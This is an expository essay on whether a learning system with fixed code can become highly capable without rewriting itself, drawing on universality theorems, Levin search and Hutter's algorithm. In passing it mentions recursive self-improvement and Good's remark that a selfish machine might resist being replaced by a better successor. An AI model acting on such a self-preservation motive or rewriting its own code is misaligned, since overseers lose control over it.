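# Can a fixed general learner reach very high capability without self-modification?

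## What stays fixed in a learning system and what counts as self-modification

A learning system is a computer program that gets better at some task through experience. In most such systems, training changes a large collection of numbers that the program reads and writes, but not the program itself. What the system learns is stored in those numbers or in records it keeps. A *fixed general learner*, or fixed learner for short, is a learning system that can learn many kinds of task and whose code stays the same while its numbers, memory and skills change. Given enough data and computing power, a fixed learner might become arbitrarily capable, or it might reach a point where it has to rewrite its own code to improve further.

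People have disagreed for decades about whether a fixed general learner can become very capable without rewriting itself, partly because they have meant different things by "rewrite", "itself" and "capable". The answer determines whether preventing a system from changing its own code would limit how capable it can become.

### From the child machine to seed AI

Turing (1950) guessed that a program able to pass for a human in typed conversation would need no more than about $10^9$ binary digits. At his own rate of about a thousand digits a day, sixty people might write it in fifty years if they threw nothing away. He wanted a quicker method, so he proposed writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped the child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets." A teacher would train the machine by reward and punishment, and also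 through a symbolic language, because rewards and punishments alone carry very little information. In Turing's plan, only the experimenter changes the child program, by building one child machine, seeing how well it learns, and then trying another. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection.

The statistician I. J. Good proposed having a machine design other machines. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, imagined educating a machine as clever as a gifted human, teaching it how it was built and asking it to design a larger and more economical one. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, made the statement that most later writers quote. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".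 Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good expected it to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and did not try to guess what principles its descendants would follow. His argument has one machine building another and does not require a machine to edit its own program.

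Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, defined a *seed AI* as an AI designed for "self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". He divided any improving process into an improver and the content it works on. In weak self-improvement, the content improves while the improver stays much the same. His example is human culture, which has grown at an accelerating pace because knowledge makes further knowledge easier to get, although human brains have changed little. In strong self-improvement, gains in the content directly increase the improver's intelligence. In his account, a seed AI benefits from this loop only once it already has some general intelligence to put into it. LessWrong's *Seed AI* defines the term more narrowly, as a system that recursively rewrites its own source code without human intervention.

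*Recursive self-improvement* is repeated improvement in which each improved version is better at making the next. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015) describes a program that speeds up other programs and is run on its own code. He supposes that it might gain 20% on the first pass, 3% on the second, and nothing after a few more. The program improves itself, but the gains soon stop, so this doesn't qualify as recursive self-improvement. Yampolskiy also excludes buying more memory, because it doesn't make the system better at improving itself, but he would count engineering a faster kind of memory.

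### The layers of one small network

A concrete system makes it easier to see what stays put. Take a recurrent neural network that reads text one character at a time and predicts the next character. "Recurrent" means that the network feeds its own previous state back in as an input. At step $t$ it computes

$$h_t = \tanh(W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b), \qquad p_t = \mathrm{softmax}(V h_t + c).$$

$x_t$ is the current character, written as a list of 100 numbers, one for each possible character. $h_t$ is a list of 512 *activations*, the network's running state. The function tanh squeezes each activation to between −1 and 1. Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to one, so $p_t$ is the network's forecast for the next character. The 365,156 entries of $W$, $U$, $V$, $b$ and $c$ are the *weights*, which start out random.

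To train the network, an engineer runs it over a stretch of text and has the program compute a loss,

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_t(x_{t+1}),$$

which is large when the network gave low probability to the characters that in fact came next. The program then works out, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight moved a little, and moves all of them a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

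$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L.$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $\eta$ for the step size. This is gradient descent, the system's *learning rule*, which is the procedure that turns experience into changes in weights or memory. The program repeats the step many thousands of times on fresh text.

| Layer | In this network | When it changes in ordinary learning |
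|---|---|---|
| Source code | The text of the program, including the architecture (which quantities feed into which) | Never |
| Learning rule | The gradient step, a few lines of that code | Never |
| Weights | 365,156 numbers | At every training step |
| Activations | The 512 numbers in $h_t$ | At every character, during training and afterwards |
| External memory | Nothing here, unless engineers attach a file or database | Whenever the system writes to it |

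Engineers often stop updating the weights when training ends, which leaves a *frozen model*. Its activations still change with every character, and so does its external memory if it has one. Large language models have a different architecture from this small network, but the same layers.

The engineer sets the network's size, and the same code that runs with 512 units will run with 5,000 or five million. It seems best to count size as a resource, like data or processor time, so that a larger copy of the network is the same learner with more resources. Otherwise "unlimited compute" would mean very little, since a network of fixed size can store only a limited amount.

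We can learn little about a system's behavior from its fixed code. Two copies of the program, one trained on French novels and the other on records of chess games, share every line of code but do quite different things. They differ in the *learned program*, the computation that the trained weights carry out. Turing saw that this could look paradoxical. If a machine's rules should describe completely how it will react, whatever happens to it, how can learning change them? He answered that the complete rules are "time-invariant" and that learning changes lesser rules, "claiming only an ephemeral validity". He suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. In the network, the gradient step corresponds to the constitution, and the learned expectation that *u* follows *q* corresponds to ordinary legislation. Turing also warned that the teacher of such a machine would often be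 largely ignorant of what was going on inside it, and an engineer who has read every line of the code may likewise have little idea what the learned program does.

### Borderline cases

*Self-modification* means that a system itself changes its own code, learning rule or architecture. When programmers rewrite the training code between one model and the next, they produce a series of fixed learners, none of which has modified itself. The term doesn't imply improvement. Yampolskiy uses it only for software that disguises its own code without improving it, as some viruses do to escape detection, and treats improvement and recursive improvement as further levels.

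By this definition, updating the weights is plain learning. The program is doing what its text specifies, however much the behavior shifts.

A system is harder to classify when what it learns is itself a way of learning. Suppose engineers train a network on thousands of short games. Each game has two levers that pay out at different hidden rates, and at every step the network receives its last choice and whether that choice paid. To do well, it has to use its early pulls to find out which lever is better and keep a running record of the results in its activations. The engineers then freeze the weights. In a new game, the network starts with no information about which lever is better, and its choices still improve even though gradient descent has stopped. This is *meta-learning*, in which training produces a learning procedure that nobody wrote and that runs in the activations. The code and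 its built-in learning rule have not changed, so the definition counts this as learning.

In a mailing-list exchange, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel described the human brain as self-modifying because people learn and revise high-level learning algorithms, even though the low-level ones are fixed. He distinguished this from two hypothetical brains, one that could insert new neurotransmitters and one that could rebuild itself molecule by molecule. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: Seed AI milestones*, replied that the human brain does only weak self-improvement, which is learning, and that only the two hypothetical brains had the strong kind. They disagreed mainly about which changes count as self-modification, and some writers doubt that anyone can draw that line cleanly.

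A system may also write a tool, such as a short program that searches a large table, save it to external memory, and run it when needed. This gives the system a new ability but leaves the code that trains and runs the learner unchanged. Tool-writing therefore also counts as learning rather than self-modification, though less clearly. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, calls writing more code the most obvious way for an intelligent program to extend its capabilities, and imagines a software mind growing through such additions the way a young animal grows into a large one. If a system routes every decision through tools it wrote, the unchanged core may contribute little to its behavior.

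A *scaffold* is the ordinary software around a model that manages its prompts, memory and tools. Whether a model that edits its scaffold is modifying itself depends on whether the scaffold counts as part of the system. Suppose a frozen language model is allowed to edit the scaffold's files and rewrites the routine that selects which old notes to return to the model's context. The combined system of model and scaffold has then modified itself in the full sense, although the model's own code is unchanged. Both descriptions are accurate, so a claim about such a system has to specify whether it is about the model alone or the combined system.

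The last case is the *successor*, a separate system that an AI designs or trains without changing its own code. This is what Good had in mind. It involves no self-modification as defined above, though a chain of successors, each better at building the next, is still recursive self-improvement. Good wrote that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself with a better one, and that people could solve this by letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. Yampolskiy sees little difference between improving oneself and building a successor, because when a system replaces most of its source code from one generation to the next, it is hard to say what the "self" in self-improvement refers to. He suggests reading the phrase as recursive *source-code* improvement, in which a system tries to create a different system that is better at the same goals.

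### Three claims about "very high capability"

The question of whether a fixed learner can reach very high capability covers at least three claims, and an argument that settles one may leave the others unsettled.

**(a) Unlimited capability in the limit.** As data and compute grow without bound, so does what the fixed learner can do. Hall asks a related question, whether learning has a threshold of capability beyond which a program can improve itself without limit. His analogy is *computational universality*, the ability of ordinary computers, given unlimited time and memory, to carry out any computation that a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can. He does not require that the program's code stay fixed, so (a) is the stricter claim. He distinguishes the threshold from the ability to build an equal, since a human-level AI might build another human-level AI and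 never get further. Claim (a) is also an idealization, because the laws of physics as now understood rule out growth without end, as the philosopher David Chalmers notes in *The Singularity* (2010), his analysis of Good's argument.

**(b) Capability well above human level with feasible resources** has to be reached with amounts of data and compute that people could really assemble. Chalmers defines AI+ as AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ as AI at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. "Well above human level" lies somewhere past the start of AI+ and need not reach AI++.

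Anyone arguing about (b) should also settle whether speed counts. Hall calculates that ten years of hardware progress at the historical rate would let a human-level AI run a thousand times as fast as a person, reading an average book in one second with full comprehension. Chalmers does not count extra speed alone as extra intelligence. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge also separates the two. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), he calls a fast human-equivalent mind "weak superhumanity" and asks whether a thousand years of life as a very fast dog would add up to any human insight. Still, a fast human-equivalent mind might be enough for a great deal of practical work.

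**(c) Keeping pace with rivals that do change their code.** This claim compares a fixed learner with its rivals. A fixed learner could surpass every human and still fall steadily behind a competitor that rewrites its own learning rule. It could also keep pace without being very capable, if rewriting helped the competitor little. Vinge made a similar comparison for built-in rules of conduct. He thought that rules strict enough to be effective would leave a machine clearly less able than versions without them, and that human competition would then favor the more dangerous models. Whether a ban on self-modification would put a machine at a similar disadvantage depends on how much rewriting helps, which neither (a) nor (b) settles. A proof of (a) might also leave (b) open, because it might require more computation than anyone could ever supply.

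## The argument from the universality of recurrent networks

An argument from the theory of computation seems to settle the question in the fixed learner's favor. It has three steps:

1. A recurrent network of fixed size can run any program, if its weights have the right values.
2. A superhuman mind, if it is computable at all, is a program.
3. So some setting of the weights gives that mind, and nobody has to change the network's code to get it.

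The argument is about which weights exist. It leaves open their *learnability*, meaning whether training would find them with feasible data and compute. The result would still be useful, because it would mean that the fixed code doesn't limit what the system could become.

*Foundations of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Siegelmann, 1993) discusses the best-known objection to the claim that a mind is a program, Roger Penrose's argument that biological intelligence may depend on quantum processes that no Turing machine can reproduce. Anyone who thinks a computer could in principle reason as well as a person has already set this objection aside. The claim that a network of fixed size can run any program needs a closer look, because it is a theorem that holds only under certain conditions.

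### A stack of bits in a single number

Older theory dealt with units that are either on or off. A network of $N$ such units has at most $2^N$ states, so it is a *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed number of states and no other memory. Such a machine can check whether a string contains an even number of 1s, but not whether the two halves of an arbitrarily long string match, because it would have to store the whole first half.

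Siegelmann and Sontag got around this limit in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* (1992; journal version 1995) by letting each unit take any rational value between 0 and 1. Each unit applies the function $\sigma$ to the weighted sum of its inputs. This function leaves values between 0 and 1 unchanged and turns lower values into 0 and higher values into 1. They proved that a network of such units can simulate any Turing machine.

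A Turing machine has a finite table of rules and an unlimited tape of symbols. At each step it reads one square of the tape, then follows the table to write a symbol there, move one square left or right and enter a new state. If we cut the tape at the square the machine is reading, the two halves behave like *stacks*, piles from which one can take only the top item. Moving right means taking a symbol off the right-hand pile ("popping" it) and putting one on the left-hand pile ("pushing" it). So a network that can implement two stacks and a rule table can simulate a Turing machine.

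The trick is to store a whole stack in the activation of one unit. Let $a_1, a_2, \dots, a_k$ be the bits in the stack, from the top down. Siegelmann and Sontag write them as the digits of a number in base 4, with the digit 1 standing for bit 0 and the digit 3 for bit 1:

$$q = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{2a_i + 1}{4^i}.$$

An empty stack is encoded as $q = 0$, and the stack 1, 0, 1 as $q = 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 55/64$. Every stack operation is then simple arithmetic on $q$.

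| Operation | Formula | Result for the stack 1, 0, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Read the top bit | $\sigma(4q - 2)$ | $\sigma(23/16) = 1$ |
| Test for a non-empty stack | $\sigma(4q)$ | $\sigma(55/16) = 1$ |
| Push bit $b$ | $q/4 + (2b+1)/4$ | Pushing 0 gives $119/256$ |
| Pop | $4q - 2\,\mathrm{top} - 1$ | $55/16 - 3 = 7/16$ |

The result of the pop is easy to check. The remaining stack is 0, 1, and its code is $1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16$.

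Encoding the bits 0 and 1 as the digits 1 and 3 in base 4 leaves a gap between the values of stacks with different top bits. A stack with 0 on top always lies between $1/4$ and $1/2$, and a stack with 1 on top lies between $3/4$ and 1, so a function that rises smoothly across the gap can read the top bit exactly. Ordinary binary would work less well because it has no such gap. A stack with 0 on top and a long run of 1s beneath it can have a value arbitrarily close to that of a stack with 1 on top and only 0s beneath.

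### The universal network

The rule table still has to decide which operation each stack undergoes. A row of units represents the machine's current state, with at most one of them on. The network should apply an operation only when the state and the stack readings call for it, and the obvious way to do that is to multiply the result by a control bit $x$ that is 1 or 0. But these units can only add. Siegelmann and Sontag therefore obtain the product from an addition and the clipping function:

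$$x\,q = \sigma(q + x - 1).$$

If $x = 1$, the right-hand side is $q$. If $x = 0$, the sum is at most zero, so $\sigma$ cuts it to 0. This construction refuted Pollack's conjecture that a universal network needs real multiplication between units.

Siegelmann's thesis counts the units. A machine with $s$ states and $p$ stacks takes

$$s + 12p + 3^p s + 2 + 2p$$

of them. The term $3^p s$ is the number of combinations that the network has to detect, since the machine is in one of $s$ states and each stack is empty, has 0 on top or has 1 on top. A *universal* Turing machine is one that can imitate any other machine from a description on its tape. Siegelmann estimates that a universal machine with two stacks needs 84 states, which gives 870 units, and input and output take another 16. The total is 886. She calls this very conservative, and the estimates had already fallen a long way: Siegelmann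 and Sontag (1991), in *Turing Computability with Neural Nets*, had needed just under 100,000 units, and their 1992 version needed 1,058.

The network is also reasonably fast by the standards of such proofs. If a Turing machine takes $T$ steps on some input, Siegelmann can build a network that does the same computation in $T$ steps plus a time proportional to the length of the input. But because these networks are so powerful, some simple questions about them have no general answer. No procedure can tell, for every such network, whether a given unit will ever reach 0, since that procedure would also solve the halting problem, the unsolvable problem of telling whether a program ever stops.

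The 886 units have the same weights whatever program they run. The program enters as data, a string of bits on the simulated tape. To get the conclusion about weights, we could instead store the string in one of the weights, using the same base-4 code. Either way, somebody or something has to supply the program, and nobody has a program for a superhuman mind.

### What finite precision takes away

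The construction works only if $q$ can have as many digits as the stack has symbols. Each symbol takes one base-4 digit, which is two bits. A standard double-precision number has 53 significant bits, so it can hold about 26 symbols. When the network pushes another one, the division by 4 moves every digit one place to the right, and the hardware rounds off the last digit, which held the symbol at the bottom of the stack.

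Two such stacks hold about 52 symbols of tape. A stack of up to 26 bits has $2^{27} - 1$ possible contents, so two stacks and 84 control states give about $1.5 \times 10^{18}$ configurations. Because this number is finite, the universal network is a finite automaton when it runs on real hardware.

Noise does similar damage. Popping multiplies $q$ by 4, so it also multiplies any error in $q$ by 4. Ten pops multiply an error by $4^{10}$, or about a million, so an error of one part in a million becomes as large as the whole range of the unit. Siegelmann correctly says that small enough changes leave the computation intact over any finite time, but the size of change it can tolerate shrinks as that time gets longer. *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks* (Cabessa and Strozecki, 2023) cites results that analog noise reduces the power of such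 networks to that of finite automata or less.

For a computation of $T$ steps, a number of bits proportional to $T$ is enough precision, according to a lemma in Siegelmann's thesis. So a network with a fixed number of units can run longer programs only if its units hold longer numbers, because Siegelmann and Sontag store the growing memory in the digits of those numbers.

A physical network of fixed size can run only the programs that fit in its memory, so the literal claim that it can run any program is false. The argument doesn't collapse just because the network is a finite automaton. A laptop is one too, since it has a fixed number of bits and therefore a fixed number of states, but knowing this doesn't help us predict what software it can run. The 886-unit network is hopeless because its memory is tiny. A network with a trillion units would still be a finite automaton, but we can infer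 almost nothing from that alone about how capable it could be.

### Letting the memory grow

The natural solution is to keep each unit's precision fixed and add memory as needed. When one number is full, the system can continue the stack in a new unit. Chung and Siegelmann took this approach in 2021 for networks with bounded precision. Engineers can also attach an external memory, such as a file that the network reads and writes by address, to serve as the Turing machine's tape. A language model can use its own output in the same way, because the text it writes becomes part of its input.

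None of these repairs involves self-modification, because the code specifies from the start when to add a unit or write to the file, and it stays the same while the memory fills up. But the theorem now applies to the network together with its memory, and the network alone is still finite. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, criticize some of the earlier results on this point, including Chung and Siegelmann's, which they describe as relying on external mechanisms to manage memory.

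Feeding output back in as input matters most for *transformers*, the architecture behind most large language models. A transformer processes all the words of its input in parallel through a fixed number of layers. Siegelmann points out that the number of layers in a network without feedback limits how long its computation can run. A transformer with 100 layers does 100 rounds of computation before it produces the next *token* (a word or piece of a word), whether the question is ten words long or ten thousand. Some problems seem to need a chain of dependent steps that grows with the input, so a fixed number of rounds would be too few for long inputs. Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith made this limit precise in 2022 by showing that circuits of constant depth can simulate an idealized transformer.

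A language model can get past the limit by writing a *chain of thought*, a series of intermediate reasoning steps, before it answers. Every token it writes becomes part of its input for the next one. If the 100-layer model writes 5,000 tokens first, it can do up to 500,000 rounds in sequence, and it can use the early tokens as notes for the later ones. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (He and Wu, 2027) cites Merrill and Sabharwal's 2024 analysis of transformers with a chain of thought for the point that it extends what a transformer computes.

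The gain depends on how much the model may write. If the length of its text can grow only as a polynomial in the length of the question, such as its square, the total work is also polynomial, so the model can't solve problems that require exponential time. A universal model would need to be able to write without limit and to reread text it wrote long ago.

### A language model as a universal machine

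Most language models have no way to do this. A model's *context window* is the largest amount of text it can take in at once, and in ordinary use, text that falls outside the window has no further effect. With a window of $N$ tokens and a vocabulary of $K$, a model that always picks its most probable next token can receive at most about $K^N$ different inputs, so it is a finite automaton.

Lewandowski and colleagues change the procedure around the model but not the model itself. They keep the text as one long string, feed the model a short window from the front, append its output to the back, and then move the window forward by one symbol. The string can grow without limit, and the window eventually reaches every part of it.

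This procedure closely resembles a Lag system, a very simple kind of computer that Wang described in 1963. A Lag system consists of a string and a list of rules. At each step it looks at the first few symbols of the string, finds the rule for them, adds that rule's output to the end and deletes the first symbol. If the string is *a b c* and there is a rule that turns *a b* into *d*, the next string is *b c d*. Lewandowski and colleagues translated a known universal Turing machine with 15 states and 2 symbols into a Lag system with 249 symbols and 1,857 rules. Of these rules, 1,843 turn two symbols into one, and the other 14 turn two symbols into two, which is how the string grows.

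The proof can now be completed by checking cases, because the model never has to process more than two symbols of the string at a time. If it gives the right output for all 1,857 pairs, it will run the universal machine correctly forever. The team tested Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct, a public model from Meta, with its randomness switched off. An automated search tried system prompts (standing instructions placed before the input), using the rules the model still got wrong to improve the next attempt. It found a prompt under which the model executes every rule correctly without further training.

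This result is closer than it may sound to the earlier ones that rely on external memory. The long string lies mostly outside the model's window, so ordinary software has to store it and slide the window along. Lewandowski and colleagues fairly say that they need no external memory beyond the string, but the string itself serves as the tape.

They also ran the test on untrained networks. They set the weights at random, froze them, and trained only a *codebook*, a pair of small translation networks. The encoder assigns each of the 249 symbols an input for the random network, and the decoder turns the random network's outputs back into symbols. Once a network exceeded a certain size, which differed by architecture, training found codebooks that made it execute all 1,857 rules. This worked for transformer-style attention networks and recurrent networks, among others.

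This is a striking result, and it seems bad for the argument from universality. A network with random weights can't answer a question, add two numbers or finish a sentence. It is nevertheless just as universal as the trained model, and as any future model that outperforms every human scientist. If a property belongs equally to all three, it can't explain why one of them is more competent than the others, and it can't tell us whether a given learner will become competent. (Some of the credit in the random case may belong to the codebook, since it is the part that went through training. That doesn't help the argument either.)

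Lewandowski and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that the many reported failures of language models at planning, logic or arithmetic can't come from an inherent computational limit, since for any computable behavior there is some prompt that produces it. In their view, training improves *programmability*, the ease of finding that prompt. This is correct, but it also applies to the random network, whose inability to add is then a failure of prompting too. In the hardest cases the prompt would have to contain the whole program for the task, so whoever found the prompt would have done the intellectual work. Running the program this way would also be very slow, because looking up one line in a table of 1,857 would take a full pass through a model of many billions of weights.

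So the theorem rules out the worry that a fixed learner's architecture makes some computable skill impossible for it, however many resources it has. It doesn't show how many resources a skill would take. This removes an obstacle to claim (a), unlimited capability in the limit, but doesn't show that learning would reach that capability. It is almost no evidence for claim (b), capability well above human level with feasible resources.

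### A small rule and a growing memory

He and Wu describe a machine that separates a fixed part from a growing part unusually cleanly. They start from the finding that LSTMs (a common kind of recurrent network) and transformers trained on strings of up to 40 symbols fail on strings of 41 to 500 symbols, even when the task is just to duplicate the string. They attribute this failure to what the learner reads when choosing an action.

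Suppose two learners are trained to reverse strings. One stores each symbol under its position and looks the positions up in reverse order. If it has trained on strings of up to 40 symbols, nothing in its experience determines what it should do at position 41. The other adds one to a counter for each symbol it reads. To answer, it repeatedly finds the symbol it read when the counter last had its current value, outputs that symbol, and subtracts one from the counter. It uses the counter only to check whether two values are the same. This learner encounters eight different situations in all, and it has encountered every one of them by the time it has seen strings of length 2.

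A physical counter has finitely many states, so it must eventually repeat a value. He and Wu build theirs from rings that all advance together and whose lengths have no common factor. Rings of length 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 use 28 units and distinguish $2 \times 3 \times 5 \times 7 \times 11 = 2{,}310$ moments before the pattern repeats. Adding rings of length 13, 17 and 19 raises the total to 77 units and the range to 9,699,690 moments. The model is inspired by the brain's spatial memory system, where "grid cells" have a similar repeating pattern, and He and Wu argue that the need to generalize explains that system's form.

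Two theorems connect this to universality. The first is that, within the range of its rings, the machine behaves exactly as it would with a counter that never repeats. The second is that with such a counter, and with time to compute between inputs, it can run any Turing machine. The rings provide only the addresses. The machine also has to store a record for every moment, so a string of a million symbols still takes about a million records.

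He and Wu can even predict how the machine fails when the memory is too short. If the range is $L$ and the machine reverses a string of $n$ random bits, with $n$ larger than $L$, its first $L$ answers are right and the rest are coin flips, so its accuracy is

$$\frac{L + \tfrac{1}{2}(n - L)}{n}.$$

With $L = 2{,}310$ and a string twice that long, it gets 75% right.

In their experiments, the machine trained on strings of up to 40 symbols and solved five benchmark tasks that no LSTM or transformer solves, including duplication and binary addition. In another test, it trained on strings of at most five symbols. The researchers then gave it larger rings, with no further training, and it reversed a string of a million symbols without error. This is better evidence for the fixed learner than a universality proof alone, because the machine learned its rule from examples and the rule still worked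 when only the memory grew. But the tasks are small and exact, and the researchers built the memory by hand from their theory, so the machine only had to learn the controller. A learner with the wrong kind of memory might have needed someone to change its architecture to do as well.

### Do changing weights exceed Turing machines?

All of this assumes that a network can compute only what a Turing machine can. Some researchers dispute this. In *Evolving Recurrent Neural Networks are Super-Turing* (2011), Cabessa and Siegelmann proved that a network whose weights change over time can solve problems that no Turing machine can. They suggest that evolution might therefore play a crucial role in what neural networks can do, which at first sight favors systems that change themselves.

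An earlier, similar result used fixed weights. *Analog computation via neural networks* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1994) allowed the weights to be arbitrary real numbers. A real number can have infinitely many digits with no pattern, so a single weight can contain an infinite table of answers. In Siegelmann's thesis, a network of about 1,000 units reads the answers from one such weight.

Cabessa and Siegelmann replace the one infinitely long weight with a sequence of finite ones. Their network answers yes-or-no questions written as strings of bits. For each length $n$, they list all $2^n$ questions, put the right answer after each, and encode the whole list as a number $q_n$ with the base-4 code. If the rule is to accept strings with an even number of 1s, the list for $n = 2$ is 00 *yes*, 01 *no*, 10 *no*, 11 *yes*, which takes 12 bits. One weight in the network takes the values $q_1, q_2, q_3$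 and so on in turn, and every other weight is constant. When a question of length $n$ comes in, the constant part of the network stores the $n$-th value when it arrives, decodes the list and looks up the answer.

For the even-number rule, this is a clumsy way to do something easy. But the same construction works for *any* set of questions, including "Does this program ever halt?", which Turing proved no general method can answer for every program. The network answers it correctly because the answers are already stored in the weight.

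| Weights | With unlimited time | With polynomial time |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed integers | What finite automata can decide | The same |
| Fixed rational numbers | What Turing machines can decide | P |
| Fixed real numbers | Every yes-or-no problem | P/poly |
| Changing, rational or real | Every yes-or-no problem | P/poly |

P is the class of problems that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time. P/poly is the larger class that it can solve in polynomial time when it also receives a string, called *advice*, that depends only on the length of the input. The advice's length must be polynomial in the input length, but the advice need not be computable.

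The proof strongly suggests that the extra power comes from the information that the changing weights bring in, rather than from the change itself. If the weights change according to a computable rule, as they do in gradient descent on a stored dataset, a Turing machine can compute the weights and activations at each step, and so can decide anything the network decides. The network can exceed Turing machines only if its sequence of weight values is uncomputable, and no training program could produce such a sequence from computable data. If the information came from outside, say in a stream of observations that happened to encode the answers, a network with constant weights could read the same stream and benefit just as much.

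Cabessa and Strozecki's later work fits this reading. They grade networks with changing weights by the *Kolmogorov complexity* of those weights, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces them. Networks whose weights have higher complexity can solve more problems in polynomial time, which gives an infinite hierarchy of classes between P and P/poly. They also note that advice of limited total length adds no power, because a programmer could include it in the machine's program. The networks' power depends closely on how much information the weights contain, which would be odd if the power came from change itself.

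Other papers extend the claim to settings that sound closer to real minds. Cabessa (2012), in *Interactive Evolving Recurrent Neural Networks Are Super-Turing*, shows that networks that exchange signals with an environment are equivalent to interactive Turing machines with advice. He takes this to support the idea that some feature of biological intelligence may be beyond current artificial intelligence. That would follow only if nature supplied brains with uncomputable advice and brains could read it despite the noise, and the theorem gives no reason to believe either. Cabessa and Siegelmann (2014), in *The Super-Turing Computational Power of Plastic Recurrent Neural Networks*, let the connections change as well as the weights. Changing the connections changes the architecture, so a network that changed its own connections would be modifying itself. The same objection applies, because a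 Turing machine can also keep track of connections that change by a computable rule.

The universality argument also applies to programs that rewrite their own code. A fixed interpreter can store such a program in memory as data, carry out its instructions one at a time, and update the stored copy whenever the program rewrites itself. With enough memory, the interpreter can compute everything the self-modifying program does without changing its own code. Rewriting may still make a system far faster, or let it learn from far less data, but it doesn't expand the set of problems the system could solve with unlimited time and memory.

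## The argument from universal learning programs

A network that can run any program is of little use until something finds the right one. Several short, fixed programs can do the finding, and their inventors have proved that they eventually solve or learn everything in a very wide class of tasks. These proofs support the fixed learner more strongly than universality does, because they cover finding a program as well as running it. They also include estimates of the resources needed to find it.

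### Levin search

Suppose we have two methods for solving a problem whose answers are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a large number, and we don't know which is faster. In *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a short guide to the field, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter suggests running both at half speed and stopping as soon as one finishes. This takes at most twice as long as the faster method alone. *Levin search*, which Leonid Levin published in 1973, extends the idea to all possible programs.

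There are infinitely many programs, so they can't all get equal shares of the computer's time. Levin search gives a program of $\ell$ bits a share of $2^{-\ell}$. (If no program is the beginning of another, these shares add up to at most the whole.) The search works in phases:

1. In phase $i$, it has a budget of $2^i$ steps.
2. It runs every program shorter than $i$ bits for $2^{i-\ell}$ steps.
3. Whenever a program outputs something, it checks whether this is a correct answer, and stops if it is.
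4. If no program has succeeded, it goes on to the next phase with twice the budget.

A program of $\ell$ bits that needs $T$ steps, including the check, gets enough time in the first phase $i$ where $2^{i-\ell}$ reaches $T$, so finding the answer takes about $2^{\ell} \times T$ steps. For example, a 40-bit program that needs 1,000 steps succeeds in phase 50, where its share is $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ steps. That phase takes up to $2^{50}$ steps, or about $10^{15}$, and all the earlier phases together take about as many again. If the program has 100 bits instead, it succeeds only in phase 110, after about $10^{33}$ steps.

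| Length of the program | As ordinary text | Steps to find a 1,000-step solution | Time at $10^{18}$ steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 5 characters | $1.1 \times 10^{15}$ | A thousandth of a second |
| 100 bits | 12 or 13 characters | $1.3 \times 10^{33}$ | 40 million years |
| 1,000 bits | 125 characters | $1.1 \times 10^{304}$ | $3 \times 10^{278}$ years |

The search program is short and never changes, yet it solves every problem of this kind that any program can solve. The factor $2^{\ell}$ stays the same as the problem gets bigger, so theorists call the method optimal up to a constant factor. But that constant is hard to dismiss, because even a solution program of only 125 characters, or 1,000 bits, makes it $2^{1000}$.

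The factor depends on what the search assumes at the start. As the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber explains in *The New AI*, Levin search can use any initial distribution $P$ over programs, and the slowdown is then $1/P(p)$ for the program $p$ that solves the problem. Dividing time by length is one choice of $P$. Suppose earlier problems have taught the searcher which pieces of code tend to be useful, so that our 100-bit program now has a probability of one in a thousand. The search then takes about a million steps instead of $10^{33}$. A fixed learner can store $P$ in memory and update it, so the exponential cost is really the cost of searching without knowledge. But the optimality proof assumes a given $P$, and Schmidhuber notes that changes to $P$ are not necessarily optimal themselves. (His later Gödel machine, which may rewrite any of its own code after proving that the rewrite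 is useful, is one response to this gap.)

### Hutter's fastest algorithm

Levin search multiplies the running time by an enormous factor. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, reduces that factor to 5. His algorithm starts from a formal description of the problem, such as a slow program that solves it, and divides the computer's time among three jobs:

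- With 10% of the time, it goes through all proofs in a formal logic. When a proof shows that some program $p$ solves the problem within a time bound $t_p$, it adds both to a list.
- With another 10%, it calculates the time bounds on the list for the input at hand.
- With the remaining 80%, it runs the program that has the best bound so far.

If $x$ is the input, the total time is at most

$$5\, t_p(x) + d_p \cdot \mathrm{time}_{t_p}(x) + c_p$$

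for every program $p$ with such a proof. The middle term is the time needed to calculate the bound, multiplied by a constant, and $c_p$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the input.

Hutter's example is multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices. The school method takes about $2n^3$ operations, and a known faster method takes a number proportional to $n^{2.81}$. Nobody knows whether any method needs only $n^2 \log n$. If one does, and a proof of its speed exists, then Hutter's algorithm is already that fast to within a factor of 5 for large enough $n$, even though no one has discovered the method. This seems directly relevant to claim (c), about keeping pace with rivals that change their code. A rival that rewrites itself to use a provably faster method gains at most a factor of 5 over Hutter's fixed program, once the problems are big enough.

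The trouble is in how big they have to be. Hutter gives the constants:

$$d_p = 40 \cdot 2^{\ell(p) + \ell(t_p)}, \qquad c_p = 40 \cdot 2^{\ell(\mathrm{proof}) + 1} \cdot O\big(\ell(\mathrm{proof})^2\big).$$

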